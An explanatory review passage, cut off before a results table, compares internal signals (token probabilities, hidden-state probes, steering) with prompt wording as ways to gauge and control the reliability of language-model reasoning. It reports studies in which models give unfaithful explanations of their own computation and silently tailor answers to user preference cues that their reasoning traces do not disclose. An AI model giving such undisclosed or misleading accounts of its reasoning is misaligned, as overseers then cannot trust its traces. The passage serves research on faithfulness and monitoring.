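# Internal signals and prompt wording as controls on the trustworthiness of model reasoning

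## What is being controlled, and by what

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On problems that take several steps, most current models write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Writing it improves models' performance, especially in mathematics and programming, and gives people something to inspect. These benefits don't establish how much people should trust the trace or the final answer.

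A user can try to control a model's reasoning by changing the prompt, the text that goes into the model, for instance by adding an instruction to work step by step. Software can also read the quantities the model computes as it runs, such as the probability it assigns to each token, and with enough access can overwrite them. Much recent research assumes that using these internal quantities gives more reliable control than changing the prompt. How well that assumption holds depends partly on what "trustworthy" means, because the word covers several properties that a model can have separately.

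### Correct, calibrated, faithful

Correctness means that the answer is right. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasoning trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines trustworthy reasoning by faithfulness, calibrated confidence and how easily a person can follow the trace, and treats accuracy as a separate goal.

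A simple addition problem shows that these properties can occur separately. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the computation inside the company's model Claude as it adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The answer was correct, but the explanation was unfaithful. If the model had also put its confidence at 50%, on a kind of sum it never gets wrong, its confidence would have been miscalibrated as well.

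Now suppose a different model forgets to carry, answers 85, and writes a trace that shows exactly this mistake, with a confidence of 99%. That trace is faithful, though the answer is wrong and the confidence absurd. A third model might answer 85 with 30% confidence, get 30% of such sums right, and describe a method that had no part in the computation. Only its calibration is in order. (Calibration belongs to a whole set of answers, so no single answer can have it.)

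Measurements on real models support this. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue. An output counted as faithful if the reasoning and the answer agreed both with and without the inserted argument, and if that argument changed either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. By that standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. After controlling for model and task, the researchers found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between accuracy and faithfulness.

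*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) tested faithfulness quite differently, by comparing the earlier steps that each step logically needs with the earlier steps that actually shift the model's token probabilities. Unfaithfulness again had only a weak or inconsistent relation to correctness, but it was consistently associated with greater uncertainty in the model's predictions. An internal measure of uncertainty might therefore reveal something about faithfulness even where checking the answers would not.

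A single model can fall short on all three counts. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which predicts news events from articles in its prompt, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. About 37% of its forecasts were right. Forecasts it gave with 0.93 confidence came true 70% of the time. When the researchers removed articles one at a time, the forecast moved noticeably in 460 cases. In 107 of those, or 23%, the written reasoning did not change beyond ordinary random variation. Fixing one of these faults could easily leave the others unchanged.

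### Inside the model

To choose the next token, a model represents each token so far as a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (36 in Eternis-Forecaster 8B). Each layer updates each vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

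Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output, the sequence probability:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is an output of T tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a product of 0.36. Outputs score lower simply for being longer, so researchers often take the T-th root, which here is 0.71. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this probability is the only confidence signal that exists by construction, so nothing has to be elicited or interpreted. But it is the probability of a particular wording, and a model can spread its probability over several phrasings of one fact. The score also depends on which tokens the researcher counts as the answer.

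The model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so the hidden states hold at least as much information as the probabilities. But the hidden states aren't labelled, so researchers have to fit a tool to read them, usually a small classifier called a probe. A researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, stores the hidden states, and finds weights w and a constant b such that the score w·h + b is high when the model's answer was right and low when it was wrong. Here h is the hidden state or an average of hidden states over the trace. Fitting a probe leaves the model unchanged, but it requires labelled examples, and the resulting probe may depend on the kind of examples used.

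### Scoring a confidence signal

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30. Suppose it gives another 100 at 50% confidence, of which 45 are right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which comes to 0.175:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

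Each group m contains n_m of the N answers. Zero is perfect, though the figure moves somewhat with the choice of groups.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Ranking the answers at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

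ECE and AUROC cannot substitute for each other. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which ECE is zero and AUROC is 0.5. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

On forecasting questions, Sarfati and colleagues found that their probe ranked answers about as well as the model's stated confidence, the number it writes when the prompt requests one. The AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. But anyone with labelled examples can also improve the calibration of stated confidence by rescaling it, for example by turning 0.93 into 0.70, which barely changes the ranking. A probe that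 does better only on ECE may therefore do so because of the labels rather than anything hidden in the model.

For competition mathematics, the researchers used a model whose training had rewarded calibrated confidence. Its rescaled stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe ranked answers better than any alternative (0.929 against 0.865).

Those mathematics questions were also harder than the ones the researchers had used to fit the probe. Such a difference between the data used for fitting and the data met in use is a distribution shift, and it can come from a new subject, format or level of difficulty. In the forecasting study, the probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's coverage. The ECE of stated confidence also rose, to 0.178, so the probe remained better calibrated than stated confidence.

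### Two kinds of control

A prompt heuristic is a rule of thumb for wording the input to make the model's reasoning more reliable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two classic forms, which are giving the model a few worked examples and adding "Let's think step by step". Asking the model to state its confidence or argue both sides is also a prompt heuristic. Like all text, a heuristic changes the model's hidden states, but the person who writes it can't directly control how they change. The step-by-step instruction makes less difference in reasoning models, because their training leads them to write a reasoning trace without being asked.

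With an internal signal there is first a reading and then an action. Software compares the reading with a threshold, or feeds it to a small program called a controller. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, catalogue such pairings for measures of uncertainty:

- **Abstain.** The system declines to answer when the spread of the token probabilities passes a preset limit.
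- **Choose.** It samples several traces and lets each vote for its answer, with a weight that depends on the trace's sequence probability.
- **Start or stop reasoning.** In one method for writing code, the system checks the model's uncertainty at the start of a new line and calls for written reasoning only where the uncertainty is high.

A more direct method, called steering, alters the computation itself. Anthropic's team asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

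The two kinds of control mix in practice. A model's stated confidence can determine when it abstains, just as a probe's reading can, and a probe's reading can also trigger a new prompt. A fair comparison therefore changes only one thing at a time, comparing either two readings that trigger the same action or two actions meant to achieve the same goal.

### The claim in three parts

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue in *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* that the model's own internal state should govern how its reasoning unfolds, in place of formats imposed from outside. This position combines three claims that need different evidence.

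The **information claim** is that internal signals contain information about the reliability of an answer or a trace that prompts do not elicit. It gains support if a probe or a token probability ranks right answers above wrong ones better than the best stated confidence does on the same questions, or detects an influence that the trace omits. It loses support whenever a better prompt elicits the same information.

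*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) used models to grade the quality of texts and compared scores from token probabilities with stated confidence, using a prompt that warns the model of its overconfidence and has it argue both sides. On GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, as the grading became more subjective, stated confidence kept its agreement with human experts better than token probabilities did. This is evidence against preferring token probabilities on those models, at least for grading. The paper did not test hidden states, because nobody outside OpenAI can probe them.

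The **control claim** is that acting on internal signals improves reasoning more than instructing the model does. It needs separate evidence, because an informative signal can still be a poor basis for action. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that confidence scores with good overall calibration often struggle to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question, which is what a system needs to do when it has to pick one attempt. An intervention would support the control claim if it beat a carefully written prompt on the same model, with similar compute and without harming other abilities. It would count against the claim if a prompt did as well, or if the gain remained when a random number replaced the signal.

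The **robustness claim** is that internal signals keep working under distribution shift. To test it, fit the method on one kind of input and try it on another without refitting. A probe fails if it falls to chance on the new input or does worse than the model's stated confidence. Prompts need the same test. Hsiao's full prompt improved calibration on every model, but adding the request to argue both sides lowered accuracy by between one and two points on three of five older models, with no significant loss on the newer ones, so advice about wording can go out of date as models change.

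### Who can use which control

Anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can use every method described so far, and so can a company working on its own models. Customers of a closed model send text and get text back. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, but this access has shrunk. According to Hsiao, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered it for Claude.

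According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra doesn't have this setting. Some other models in the family do, but using it turns off the reasoning whose reliability is in question.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that no frontier interface exposes hidden states. Its comparison includes 13 methods that rely on token probabilities, hidden states or related internals, and none of them could run on the three closed models it covered.

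| Access | Readings available | Controls available |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (Claude, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra) | Stated confidence; agreement among repeated answers | New wording; abstaining or voting on those readings |
| Text and token probabilities (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Sequence probability as well | Thresholds and weighted votes on it |
| Full weights | Hidden states at every layer | Probes and steering as well |

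A separately trained model can assess responses in a single pass through a text-only interface, so *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) slightly overstates its case when it presents prompting as the only family of methods that can work this way. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on responses from seven language models to predict whether a response is correct. It needs no access to the internals of the model it assesses, and it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven models, with some transfer to thirteen others.

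Customers of closed models cannot rely on published calibration figures either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

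## What changing the prompt does to reasoning

Step-by-step prompting spread because it improved results with almost no effort. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), Wei and colleagues showed that models do much better on complex problems when they write out intermediate steps, and Kojima and colleagues then got the benefit without giving the model worked examples. The usual explanation is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing down intermediate results to use later lets it spread a long calculation over many tokens.

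A prompt heuristic has practical advantages over the internal methods. It requires no labelled examples and no access to the model's weights. Anyone can read it, and a developer who finds a fault in it can change it immediately. It also carries over from one model to another. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) used ordinary English sentences in its experiments partly because every language model accepts text, whereas reading or changing hidden states requires methods specific to each architecture. Prompting also outperforms steering in some direct comparisons.

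How much step-by-step prompting helps depends on the model and the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared step-by-step prompts with prompts for a direct answer. On school mathematics problems, the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% with steps and 2% without. On labelling short film reviews positive or negative, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored one point lower with steps. The Kimi figure probably overstates the benefit. Without steps, the same model scored 3% on the film reviews, where guessing would get about half right, so most of its direct answers were probably unusable rather than wrong. Stricter answer formats, meant to rule this out, gave 0%, which is also far below guessing.

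### Prompting for faithfulness

Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether a prompt can make a model depend on the steps it writes, which is one aspect of faithfulness. They call their measure necessity. The model first reasons about a question and answers it. Software then splits the reasoning into sentences, deletes one, shows the model the question with the remaining sentences, and asks for the answer again. It does this for each sentence in turn. Necessity is the share of deletions that change the answer:

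$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,y_{-i} \neq y\,]$$

Here n is the number of steps, y is the original answer, and y₋ᵢ is the answer without step i. If two of six single-step deletions change the answer, necessity is 33%. A companion measure, sufficiency, is the share of steps that lead to the original answer when that step is the only reasoning the model sees.

The prompt experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2 and 100 film reviews. Necessity was 14.1% with the standard prompt and 15.4% with the instruction "For each step, explain WHY it is necessary and what would change without it." With that instruction, the average trace also grew from 12.3 steps to 17.6, and sufficiency fell from 96% to 89%. In a second comparison, the instruction "Break down the key sentiment indicators one by one" raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. The researchers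 concluded from these two comparisons that faithfulness is "a model property, not a prompt property".

OpenAI's o4-mini reached 88.3% necessity on reviews from the same dataset, and neither prompt brought DeepSeek-V3.2 close to that. A gap this large suggests that training matters far more than either prompt. But a test of two prompts on one model with 100 easy questions can't show that no prompt would work, and the details weaken that conclusion further.

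DeepSeek-V3.2 had three baseline necessity scores on this task: 14.1%, 11.9%, and 10.8%, the last from a larger run of 500 reviews. Their 3.3-point range exceeds the 1.3-point effect of asking for justifications, so the first comparison shows only that any effect was small. The second prompt's effect, 8.7 points, exceeds the 5-point limit the researchers had set for calling a result robust to wording. Necessity is also the percentage of steps that are necessary, so adding unnecessary steps lowers it. The standard prompt produced roughly 1.7 necessary steps per review (14.1% of 12.3) and the justification prompt roughly 2.7 (15.4% of 17.6), so the model may have added one necessary step along with several unnecessary ones.

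The choice of task probably matters most. The model could still see the review when the software deleted reasoning steps. If the phrase "very, very slow" is enough for it to recognize a complaint, it will give the same label whichever step is missing, and no instruction is likely to change that. The study's data support this reading. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a necessity of 8% on artificial reviews with a single cue and 28% on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. These results also fit Young's (2026) review of earlier work in *Lie to Me*, which describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning together.

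*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a wider test, that prompting does little for faithfulness. The researchers gave twelve models four tasks in which the written intermediate result determines the final answer. In one task, the model fills in a true-or-false rubric for a student's chemistry answer and then works out the score. The researchers changed entries in the rubric and checked whether the score changed to match. On three of the four tasks, the share of consistent cases fell by about 18 to 23 points on average when the answer had to match the intermediate result after the edit as well as before it. Stronger instructions brought only limited improvement. Handing the last step to an external tool largely removed the problem, and training the models to follow edited rubrics also helped substantially. Neither of these more effective remedies relies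 on an internal signal.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, varied the surrounding text as well as the instructions. Fifteen open-weight models answered questions on contested topics after seeing a cue about the user's preferences, such as that the user is conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a set of retrieved emails. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how many had a reasoning trace that stated the decision to tailor the answer. Every model stated this decision less often when the same text came from a tool, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

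They then tested whether instructions could fix this, measuring how often a model followed the preference without stating the decision. Asking the model to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference in this rate between tools and user messages on seven of the fifteen models. In some cases, the difference narrowed only because models became more likely to silently follow preferences in user messages. Telling the model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points on any model. So the input has a large effect on what a trace discloses, but none of these instructions reliably improves disclosure.

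### Harmless changes in wording

Anyone who controls a model through wording also needs to know how much accidental differences in wording matter. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions in ways that should not change the correct answer. They added typos and stray spaces, put blank lines or quotation marks around the prompt, added personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrased the questions. In samples of each type of change, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed. The table gives the accuracy lost to the most harmful change in each category, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

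| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change does less harm. Paraphrasing did almost no harm except to GPT-5. This is fairly good news for prompt heuristics because it suggests that exact wording seldom matters much, although GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the questions. The results for added context are less reassuring, because people put things like personas and emotional appeals into prompts on purpose.

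The researchers also worked out how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers question D correctly under wording P, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\bigr]$$

The first term captures differences in difficulty between questions, and the second captures changes in outcome on the same question. Suppose a model gets one question right under every wording and another right under half of them. The first term is then 0.0625 and the second 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the variance. In the data, wording accounted for roughly half in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat these shares as upper limits because they ran each version only once and can't separate the effect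 of wording from chance variation in the output.

A single change of wording altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The same could easily happen when comparing a prompt with an internal method, so a result based on one phrasing deserves little weight. Step-by-step reasoning, the most popular heuristic, made Claude Opus 4.5's answers more accurate but hardly any steadier. With typos, missing function words and extra spaces, the model lost 2.79 points on average without step-by-step reasoning and 2.38 points with it.

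### Inserting confidence and doubt

Text inserted partway through a model's reasoning can also change what the model does next. Saxena and Upadhyay interrupted models just before they finished reasoning and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then either answered or called a tool. The text before the inserted sentence was identical in both cases, so the difference in tool use came from that sentence.

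The experiment covered nine open-weight models and two sets of questions. In all eighteen combinations, inserting doubt into the reasoning led to more tool calls than inserting confidence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. Interrupting the reasoning without inserting anything changed almost nothing. A neutral sentence, "This is the answer I arrived at.", usually had little effect, but it cut tool use by 31 points for Qwen3-32B on one set of questions.

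The inserted sentence mostly didn't change tool use in the right places, which would have meant more calls on questions the model can't answer alone and fewer on those it can. At the median, 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do unaided, only 2 points more than random changes would achieve. This is less damning than it sounds, because the sentence was the same for every question and contained no information about any of them. A model could be selective only by combining the sentence with some signal in its own computation. Most models seem to have had at least a weak signal, since without any inserted sentence they called the tool more often on questions they would have failed in 17 of the 18 combinations. Qwen3-4B used its signal on one set of questions, where its changed decisions beat random ones by 19 points.

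A sentence can therefore strongly change what a model does, but something else has to determine when to use it. The model's stated confidence is the obvious signal, though it is often poorly calibrated. Saxena and Upadhyay suggest basing the sentence on an internal signal, such as a probe's output, which would combine the two kinds of control. They did not test this or run the tool, so nobody knows yet whether the final answers would improve. Customers of closed models may also be unable to use the method, because providers often summarise, encrypt or check the reasoning.

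### Asking for shorter reasoning

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) used two methods to make models reason more briefly. They gave Qwen3-14B a written instruction, and they used the effort setting (low, medium or high) that users can choose in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. Both methods reach the model as text. Choosing low effort adds "Reasoning: low" to the system message, but gpt-oss was trained to respond to that line.

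The researchers told Qwen3-14B the maximum number of tokens it could use for reasoning and instructed it to choose a suitable strategy. This shortened typical traces by 12–17%, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median trace length only from 3,740.5 to 3,925 tokens. When the limit was 512 tokens, 1.9% of traces stayed within it. When the researchers cut off the reasoning at the same point with and without the instruction, accuracy differed little and in no consistent direction.

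An instruction without any number worked better: "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, it reduced the median trace length from 1,083 to 679 tokens. With a cutoff at 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was too small to be sure of.

For gpt-oss, answers from low- or medium-effort reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort reasoning cut to the same length. At a fixed cutoff of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from runs where the lower-effort reasoning had finished and the high-effort reasoning had not, so the gap doesn't show that the shorter reasoning was better. High-effort reasoning can give more accurate answers if it is allowed to finish.

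Carlon and colleagues show that a numerical limit written in the prompt only weakly controls the length of this Qwen model's reasoning. They warn that their results don't establish that trained settings control length better than prompts do, because the models and the interventions differ in too many ways. Their measurements of the Qwen model's hidden states suggest a possible reason for the weak control. At the end of the prompt, a classifier could tell from the hidden states which of four limits the prompt had stated, with 94% accuracy on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. Once the reasoning began, its accuracy mostly fell to the level of guessing, so the limit did not stay in the hidden states in a form that this classifier could read.

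### Step-by-step prompts and hallucination detectors

Prompts can also interfere with the signals that internal methods rely on. A hallucination is a false or irrelevant answer that a model gives as if it were sound. Many hallucination detectors look for signs of uncertainty inside the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how prompting for step-by-step reasoning affects these detectors.

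The first experiments used multiple-choice questions and the probabilities that a model assigned to the options. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the step-by-step prompt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 90.5% to 97.7%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, fell from 24.0 to 6.6 on the paper's scale. The AUROC of the token probabilities fell from 0.86 to 0.77. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 67.4% to 87.9%, entropy falling from 67.7 to 4.9, and AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.70. A likely cause is that the model has usually settled on an option in its trace before it has to choose one, so it gives that option a high probability whether or not it is right.

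The main experiment tested 768 settings, combining four models, four datasets, three step-by-step prompts, two ways of marking answers and eight detectors. AUROC fell in 440 of them (57%), so the harm is common but far from universal. If the prompts made no difference, AUROC would still fall in about half the settings by chance.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors that compare repeated answers to the same question are more robust than those that read internal states. One of their examples may show why. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model gave a wrong answer and cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0 under the step-by-step prompt. When the researchers sampled more answers, the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, still appeared in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another.

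The study's counts don't fully fit this conclusion. Each detector appears in 96 settings. AUROC fell in 64 of them for perplexity, a score computed from the probabilities of the output tokens. It fell in 53 for a score based on hidden states and in 41 for one based on attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens. Of the two detectors that compare repeated answers, one lost AUROC in 56 settings and the other, which also uses hidden states, in 48. These counts ignore the size of each loss, but they give little reason to dismiss internal states as a group. The study also left out every detector that needs training, so its results don't cover probes, and it tested only open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

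Detection may have worsened partly because the model made fewer mistakes. On ARC-Challenge, the step-by-step prompt reduced the share of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 9.5% to 2.3%. If the prompt corrected mainly the mistakes that were easy to detect, the remaining ones would be harder to detect even if the detector had not changed. A user could then receive fewer undetected errors even though the detector performed worse.

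Changing the prompt can also change the internal signal. Suppose a developer makes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstain whenever its entropy exceeds 50. Adding a step-by-step instruction lowers average entropy from 67.7 to 4.9, so the rule almost never applies. Anyone who changes the prompt therefore has to reset the threshold. A comparison between an internal signal and a prompt heuristic likewise means little unless the researchers report the prompt they used when measuring the signal.

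## Reading reliability from probabilities and hidden states

A model's computation may contain signs that an answer is wrong, but software has to turn them into a number before anyone can act on them. Token probabilities provide such a number without labelled examples, whereas hidden states usually require a probe trained on them. Both methods should be compared with simply asking the model how confident it is.

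### Scores from token probabilities

The mean log-probability of an output is the average logarithm of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\mathrm{LL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the mean log-probability is −0.34 in natural logarithms. Raising e to that power gives 0.71, the T-th root of the sequence probability (here T = 3). A higher mean log-probability always gives a higher root, so the two scores always rank outputs in the same order.

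This score ignores the tokens that the model could have written instead. Entropy includes them, because it measures how widely the model spreads its probability at position t:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If only two tokens are possible, a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and an even split has an entropy of 0.69. Averaging the entropy over the output gives a score that is lower when the model is more confident. Another score, self-certainty, measures how far the model's probabilities are from a distribution in which every token is equally likely.

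Developers use such scores to choose among several attempts at the same question, assuming that a high-confidence trace is well reasoned. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this assumption by breaking the links between reasoning steps. Three small open-weight models each wrote ten traces per question on five sets of mathematics, science and logic problems. For each question, the researchers picked the trace with the best score, then broke the links, recomputed the scores and picked again. The candidate answers stayed the same, so accuracy could change only if a different trace now scored best.

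They broke the links in several ways. They scored each step without the earlier steps, and then without the question as well. They also shuffled the sentences, and they computed the probabilities with a far smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, because a model of that size can hardly follow a long argument. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were right, averaged over the three scores and the five benchmarks.

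| Scoring | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 48.7 | 29.1 | 31.9 |
| Earlier steps hidden | 49.4 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| Earlier steps and question hidden | 48.3 | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| Sentences shuffled | 48.4 | 29.0 | 33.0 |
| Much smaller scoring model | 48.0 | 29.3 | 31.6 |

Averaged over the three models, no disruption lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and two disruptions raised it slightly. (Kim and Kim report a 6.9-point drop for Phi when the earlier steps are hidden, but four of the five baseline figures used to calculate it are Qwen's. The table uses the Phi baselines from elsewhere in the paper, and with those there is no drop.) Rewording each sentence separately also made almost no difference, at least for Qwen on the competition problems of MATH-500.

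Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly track fluency, meaning how natural each sentence looks by itself, and familiar answer formats. Their results show that the scores barely depend on whether a step follows from the previous ones, but give less support to the claim about what the scores do track. A sentence such as "3 × 5 = 16" is improbable even in isolation, so a score could reflect local mistakes without depending on the earlier steps, and that would be more useful than measuring fluency.

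The test also had limited power to detect a loss. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, choosing among Phi's answers at random would give 23.9% accuracy, and the normal scores gave 24.9%, so accuracy had only about one point to lose. Averaging the three scores hides some larger changes. With shuffled sentences, Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 52.0% to 44.4% when answers were chosen by self-certainty, but rose from 40.4% to 42.9% when they were chosen by entropy. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so some of this is probably due to chance.

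As a remedy, Kim and Kim propose a contrastive score, which subtracts part of what a trace scores without its links:

$$R_{\text{causal}} = R - \alpha \hat{R}$$

Here R is the normal score, R̂ is the score with the links removed, and α is 0.5. Suppose trace A has a mean log-probability of −0.30 normally and −0.50 when its steps are scored in isolation, while trace B has −0.28 and −0.30. B has the higher normal score, but A has the higher contrastive score (−0.05 against −0.13) because its steps become much more probable given the earlier ones.

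Applying the contrastive score to self-certainty raised average accuracy from 38.7% to 39.1%. The contrastive version also depended more on the links, as intended. Shuffling the sentences lowered its accuracy by 1.0 point and using the small scoring model lowered it by 4.0 points, compared with 0.5 and 2.2 points for ordinary self-certainty. But the 0.4-point gain is very small, and in a separate test of different values of α, Qwen did slightly worse with α at 0.5 than at zero (51.1% against 51.8%). The contrastive score is therefore more useful as evidence for the diagnosis than as a practical method.

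Token probabilities don't do well against stated confidence either. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on trivia questions with Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.636, compared with 0.178 and 0.825 for stated confidence. The weaker result for token probability fits the earlier finding that a reasoning trace makes the final answer look near-certain, whether or not it is right. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports practically equal AUROCs on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B, at 0.676 for the log-probability of the sequence and 0.674 for stated confidence. Any evidence that internal signals contain information that prompts fail to elicit therefore has to come mainly from hidden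 states.

### A probe for correctness

Xi and colleagues built probes for Qwen3-14B and for Ministral-3-8B, another reasoning model. The procedure shows what such a reading requires:

1. The model answers about 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The prompt asks it to reason, and then to give a short answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, compares each answer with the reference answer and labels it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In a human check of 199 gradings, 198 were correct.
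3. Software stores the hidden state at the last token before the answer, when the reasoning is over but the answer hasn't begun. For Qwen3-14B, this is a vector of 5,120 numbers from layer 24 of 40.
4. Logistic regression fits the probe's 5,120 weights and its constant to the labels.

For a new question, the probe takes the hidden state h at the same position and turns the score into a probability that the answer is right:

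$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability p of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. During fitting, each example adds −log p to the loss if the answer was right and −log(1 − p) if it was wrong, so the loss is large when the probe is confident and mistaken. A penalty keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 5,120 weights and only about twice as many examples could easily fit chance patterns in the training questions.

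The researchers then compared the probe with the model's stated confidence on the same traces. They used 1,000 new questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from each of three sets that played no part in fitting the probe or choosing its layer. EntityQuestions asks for simple facts about people, places and things. NQ-open consists of questions that people typed into Google, and SimpleQA of short questions that are hard for language models. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

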